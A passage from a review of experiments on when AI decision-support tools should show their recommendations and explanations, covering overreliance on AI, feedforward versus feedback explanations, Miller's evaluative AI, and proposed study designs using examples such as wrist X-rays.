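| AI after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Time pressure:** AI from the start | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| AI after a first answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, no difference between the workflows was significant. The drop in overreliance was also far smaller than the 34-point drop in the small pilot studies with this type of puzzle. These results weaken the idea that answering first helps whenever people can check the AI's answer, because the explanations here were easy to check.

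Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's output reduced overreliance significantly but took significantly longer, and accuracy hardly changed. At these average speeds, someone who sees the AI's output from the start treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points for accuracy, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points for someone who answers first. In an emergency department with a long queue, showing the output from the start might therefore do more good despite the greater overreliance, provided that a wrong prescription is no worse than a patient left waiting.

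Designers can use different orders for different cases. Swaroop and colleagues looked at a third group, who saw no AI output, early output or late output at random from one puzzle to the next. They split this group into the half who overrelied more and the half who overrelied less. Under time pressure, the half who overrelied more were 55% accurate on hard puzzles with early output and 70% accurate with late output. On easy puzzles they were about as accurate either way, and faster with early output. The half who overrelied less generally took longer when they answered first, with little or no improvement in accuracy.

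The researchers therefore suggest asking people for their own answer first only when the case is hard and they tend to overrely on the AI. Software could identify these people from the early part of a session, since those who overrelied in the first half of the experiment usually overrelied in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict overreliance. Designers might use the AI's uncertainty to estimate how hard a case is.

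Nobody has tested this rule on new people. The 55% and 70% figures come from roughly two dozen participants, and the researchers seem to have grouped those participants using the same answers they then compared. Someone who happened to accept several bad early recommendations would count as overreliant and also lower that group's accuracy with early output, which would exaggerate the benefit of waiting.

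Changing the display from case to case can also affect how much people rely on the AI. Without time pressure, people overrelied more on early output when they saw it on only some puzzles than when they saw it on every puzzle. The effect did not appear under time pressure, perhaps because people in a hurry already relied on the AI so heavily. Noti and Chen had similarly reported that people rely more on advice they see less often. They had also improved people's predictions of reoffending by showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. If designers can predict well when that is the case, extra reliance on the recommendations they show does little harm. With the rule for the aliens, extra reliance could reduce accuracy somewhat, because the software would still show early output on every easy case, including those the AI gets wrong.

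## Changing the timing of the explanation alone

Most of the experiments on order moved the recommendation and the explanation together or included no explanation, so they can't show the effect of the explanation's timing alone. Cabitza and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with heart traces, but they varied when people saw the AI's diagnosis and showed everyone the written explanation at the end. To isolate the effect of the explanation's timing, researchers have to show the recommendation at the same point for everyone and vary when the explanation appears.

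### An experiment that would isolate the explanation

Suppose every doctor sees the X-ray and the recommendation at the same moment, gives an answer, and can revise it on the next screen. The groups differ only in whether and when they see the patch.

| Group | With the X-ray | After the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early explanation | Recommendation and patch | Nothing new |
| Late explanation | Recommendation | Patch |
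| No explanation | Recommendation | Nothing new |

As with the review summaries, the fair comparison is between final answers, since by then the first two groups have seen the same material. If the early group's final answers agree more often with wrong recommendations, the early patch has had a lasting effect. The group without a patch shows how many doctors change their answer just because they get a second chance.

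The researchers could also withhold the recommendation until every doctor has given a first answer, and show the patch before that answer, after it, or never. This version would test whether a rationale can influence someone's judgement without a recommendation, whereas the first version tests whether a rationale increases the influence of a recommendation already on the screen.

The problem with the second version is that a patch over a crack in the bone largely reveals the recommendation. Researchers could measure this by showing other people the explanations without the recommendations and asking them to guess what the AI recommended. If they nearly always guess correctly, showing the explanation early also reveals the recommendation early.

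Either version would need many participants. If an early patch raised acceptance of wrong recommendations from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 such decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the AI were wrong on five of each doctor's X-rays, each group would need more than 300 doctors.

### Moving the rationale while the answer stays put

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied only when the explanation appeared. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. A step-by-step rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the person pressed a button. Each person saw six answers in one of these formats and decided whether to accept each one.

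People accepted 89% of answers when the rationale appeared immediately, 95% when it came after a delay, and 88% when they had to ask for it. Neither these differences nor those in trust and confidence were significant. The researchers concluded that users cared less about how the reasoning appeared than about how reliable it was.

The experiment was too small to settle this. With about 23 people per format, the 6-point gap between the immediate and delayed rationales is compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly 14 points in the same direction to 2 in the opposite direction. The short delay also ended before people decided, so everyone who waited could still read the rationale first. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when an explanation arrives after a judgement. Kokje and colleagues, who delayed only a similarity rating by putting it behind a key press, also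 found no significant difference in accuracy.

The content of the rationale did affect acceptance. Half of the rationales included a deliberate error. For example, one placed Miami in California before correctly concluding that the city is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. A closing sentence expressing certainty raised acceptance to 96%, while one expressing doubt lowered it to 84%. The Miami answer was correct with either rationale, so anyone who rejected it because of the error was underrelying on the AI.

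*Value of AI Explanations*, an experiment registered by Chan (2025), comes closer to changing only the timing of the explanation. Participants would be told that an AI had rated a loan applicant a high default risk, and would predict whether the applicant repaid. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the rating. Some would see it before predicting, and others only after their prediction was locked. Chan planned to recruit 1,000 people, and the registration gives no results.

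The main outcome is how much people will pay for the explanation. People who can see it only after their prediction is locked have no reason to buy it except curiosity, so the difference in bids between the two groups would show how much people value an explanation as help with the decision. But the late group predicts without an explanation and can't revise afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether a late explanation influences people less than an early one.

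Each participant also repeats the task with a private note saying that the applicant spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training programme. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant dismissal. The participant therefore has a good reason to overrule the AI if the gap is the main feature in the explanation, but the note is of little use if the main feature is something else. An early explanation can help people in a way the bare recommendation can't, by showing them whether what they know is relevant.

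With on-demand displays, people who ask for an explanation differ from people who don't, and the bidding could also solve this problem. Under the procedure Chan chose, a random draw sets the price, and everyone who bid at least that much buys the explanation. Among people who made the same bid, only chance determines who sees it, so comparing their predictions would be fair.

Comparing an explanation with no explanation is much easier than changing only its timing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding a written explanation to AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanation did not measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice. The evidence is borderline, since the reported p-value of .025 appears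 to come from a one-sided test and would be about .05 in the usual two-sided test. The experiment suggests that explanations can help a little, but it didn't vary when they appeared.

### Feedforward and feedback explanations

Researchers studying expert systems were already classifying explanations by their timing in the 1990s. These programs, also called knowledge-based systems, apply rules collected from specialists. The idea that they should explain themselves goes back to MYCIN, an early medical program, and designers came to take it for granted. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996), Dhaliwal and Benbasat objected that the idea had no theoretical basis. They looked for one in theories of learning, from which they took the terms feedforward and feedback.

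A feedforward explanation comes before the person's judgement, and a feedback explanation comes after the system's conclusion. In the wrist example, feedforward might be a note that swelling over a particular bone makes a fracture more likely, while feedback would give the reasons for concluding that this patient's wrist is broken. The two differ in content as well as timing, because an explanation can't justify a conclusion that the system has not yet presented. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

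Dhaliwal's *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* tested feedforward and feedback explanations in 1993 with 80 novices and experts who used a system for financial analysis. People used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones. They used explanations least when they agreed with the system almost completely or hardly at all.

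Participants who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgements, but using more feedforward explanations was not linked to accuracy. Only those who used more feedforward explanations found them more useful. Since participants chose how many explanations to use, these differences may partly reflect the kind of person who reads them. For example, a careful analyst might both read more feedback and make better judgements.

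A later experiment tested a fully working system with 64 partners and managers and 82 junior staff, all insolvency professionals. They followed the system's recommendation more often when explanations were available. Junior staff used more feedforward explanations, and senior staff used more feedback explanations. Senior staff who used more feedback explanations also followed the recommendation more. The explanations did not necessarily persuade them, because they chose when to read one, as people do with an on-demand display.

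*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) compared groups of experts with groups of novices and found that experts were more critical of a knowledge-based system and less likely to be persuaded by it. The two results are compatible if experts are unimpressed by a conclusion alone but respond to reasons they can assess. Testing this would require giving feedback explanations to a random half of the experts, whether or not they asked for them.

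### Perceptions of early and late explanations

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied whether 303 participants saw an explanation beforehand, afterwards, or both. They also varied whether the AI's performance showed algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in its results. They measured how well participants felt their trust was calibrated (matched to what the system deserved), how well they understood the system, and how satisfied they were with the experience and the interface.

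Explaining beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased; otherwise, explaining afterwards seemed better. Perhaps an early explanation prepares people to notice unfair results but distracts them when there are none. People who saw explanations at both times tended to report better-calibrated trust whether or not the AI was biased, although the repetition was a drawback.

These outcomes are perceptions, not reliance. A person can feel that their trust is well calibrated and still accept most of the AI's wrong answers. Dhaliwal's results are a reason for caution, because the explanations people found more useful were not the ones associated with better judgements. Spillner and colleagues likewise found that explanations were associated with higher trust only when people had answered first, but this higher trust did not account for the increase in overreliance.

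"Before" and "after" can also refer to events other than the person's judgement. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues study explanations given before or after an autonomous system acts. A passenger who learns why a car is about to brake may not have made any judgement for the explanation to influence. Even in decision support, an explanation shown before the recommendation can come before or after the person has made up their mind. Results about one kind of timing may therefore not apply to the other.

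### Miller's case against recommendations

Showing an explanation without a recommendation separates the explanation's effect from that of a recommendation on the screen. Miller argued for designs of this kind in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, though his aim was to improve decisions, not to isolate the explanation's effect in experiments. He asks readers to imagine one friend, Bluster, who tells them what to do and then why, and another, Prudence, who asks what they are thinking of doing and gives them the evidence for and against it.

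Miller thinks AI decision support should be more like Prudence, and he calls this approach evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions down to three. The doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's location and colour support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other conditions in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

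His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People make decisions by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence about them.
2. A recommendation makes them fixate on one hypothesis.
3. An explanation of the recommendation argues for that hypothesis, and doesn't help people to test their own.
4. A tool that supplies evidence for and against the hypotheses people choose will therefore lead to better decisions, with less overreliance and underreliance.

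The first step draws on research by Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then check them one by one. Miller therefore opposes designs that try to replace intuition with slow, structured thinking. He cites a study of gastroenterology diagnosis in which intuition did significantly better.

His evidence on fixation includes a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people negative evidence, but a weaker one for removing the recommendation. A doctor could treat "fracture present" as the conclusion to test, if the tool also showed the evidence against it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people seemed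 to accept fewer wrong answers when explanations argued both for and against the AI's answer, even though the answer remained on the screen.

The third step is true of most explanations, and even contrastive ones usually support the AI's answer. Miller extends the point to cognitive forcing, which he describes as showing the explanation but withholding the recommendation. But the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues withheld both the explanation and the recommendation, so it provides no evidence about seeing an explanation first.

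The last step is the most open to objection. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but replies that they will have more control and that the tool will fit the way they already think. He also expects the tool to take more effort to use. When he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but he thinks participants in experiments will probably choose the easier option and make worse decisions.

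People may also judge the evidence unfairly, as those responsible for a failing investment seemed to do in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues. Showing both sides does not prevent this. A doctor who favours "no fracture" can still ask about that hypothesis first, find the supporting evidence convincing, and dismiss the rest.

Withholding the recommendation also has a drawback when the AI is much more accurate than the person. If the AI is right on 95% of X-rays and the doctor on 80%, the recommendation is the most useful part of the tool's output, and a doctor who sees only the evidence may not reach the same answer. Miller partly accepts this. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore the options, and thinks recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale.

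### How evidence can give away the answer

Removing the recommendation does not always hide it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which tests Miller's proposal, uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, the usual formula is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

For example, a certain kind of swelling might occur in 60% of patients with a broken wrist and 20% of those without one. The ratio is 3, so the weight is positive and the swelling supports "fracture". If the swelling were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the weight would be zero.

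If the findings are independent of one another within each group of patients, their weights can simply be added together:

log odds of h after the findings = log odds of h before + sum of the weights

A doctor who sees long bars for every finding that favours a fracture, and short bars for those against it, can infer what the AI would have recommended. Miller's skin tool reveals less about the AI's answer, but it still removes four of the seven conditions from consideration. If the correct diagnosis is one of those four, the doctor may never look at it. Designers who want to avoid fixation on an answer therefore have to consider how much the evidence they show reveals about the AI's conclusion.

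### Tests of evidence without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied whether people learn from AI assistance while making decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation, either before or after making their own choice, made better decisions than people without help but did not learn. People who saw only an explanation made better decisions and also learned, perhaps because they had to think about the explanation to work out the answer. The study focused mainly on learning, so it provides little evidence about whether people would accept a wrong answer.

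*From Evidence to Decision* reports two experiments that compared Miller's approach with an explanation alone and with a recommendation plus an explanation. People who could explore the evidence for each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who were given a recommendation. They overrelied less but underrelied slightly more.

When there is no recommendation to follow, overreliance can only mean giving the answer that the AI would have recommended when that answer is wrong. People who don't know the AI's answer will give it less often, even if they are no better at recognising bad evidence. The gain in accuracy is therefore more informative than any drop in overreliance.

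Participants using the hypothesis-driven design also paid more attention to the evidence than to their own background knowledge. That could be what Miller hoped for, but it could also be a new form of dependence on the AI. If the tool leaves out something important, a person who considers only its evidence will miss it too.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added a group without any AI and a group that received both a recommendation and the evidence. Evidence for and against each option did not significantly improve performance, and people engaged little with it. Miller feared this outcome, which suggests that removing the recommendation is not enough to make people read the evidence.

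*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers the most useful comparisons. It randomly assigned people in the UK to five conditions and analysed results from 290 of them. Participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported their judgement.

| Condition | Recommendation | Other information from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | None |
| Recommendation | Yes | None |
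| Recommendation and explanation | Yes | Explanation and signs of uncertainty |
| Recommendation and exploration | Yes | Evidence for alternative interpretations |
| Hypothesis-driven | No | Evidence and uncertainty to explore |

No two conditions differ only in timing. The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of the recommendation, because people in both conditions could explore the evidence. Comparing the second and third rows shows the combined effect of the explanation and the signs of uncertainty.

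The researchers found similar performance but a difference in bias. d′ measures how well people could tell whether a theme was present, and c measures their general readiness to say that it was. c does not measure their readiness to reject the AI's recommendations, because a person can become readier to report themes in general without relying more on the AI. But the result does show that two designs can produce similar accuracy and different kinds of mistake.

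### Anchoring on a reason or on an answer

A doctor might reject the AI's "fracture present" but still examine only the part of the bone that the AI highlighted. Only some of the study designs could detect this kind of anchoring.

| Design | What it can show about the rationale | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation move together | Nothing separately | Which of the two anchored people |
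| Recommendation fixed, explanation moves | Whether an early rationale strengthens the pull of an answer | Whether a rationale anchors people without an answer |
| Explanation present or absent | Whether the rationale has any influence | Whether its timing matters |
| Explanation without a recommendation | Whether the rationale influences people by itself, if it doesn't reveal the answer | Whether its timing matters, unless some people see it later |

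What an experiment measures matters as much as how it is designed. Every experiment on reliance records whether people gave the AI's answer, but a rationale may also influence why they gave it or what else they noticed. For example, an X-ray might show faint lines on two different bones, only one of which is broken. All the doctors see the AI's answer, "fracture present", but half see the first line highlighted as the explanation and half see the second. Asking them which bone is broken could then show whether the highlighting influenced them, even if they all agree that there is a fracture.

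Because the recommendation is the same for everyone, any difference in the bone doctors name must come from the patch. To test whether the patch influences doctors more when they see it first, a researcher could show it to some before they name a bone and to others only afterwards, with a chance to revise their answer. Agreement with the recommendation could be 100% in every group, so a researcher who measured only agreement would miss the effect, even though half of the doctors might put the cast in the wrong place.
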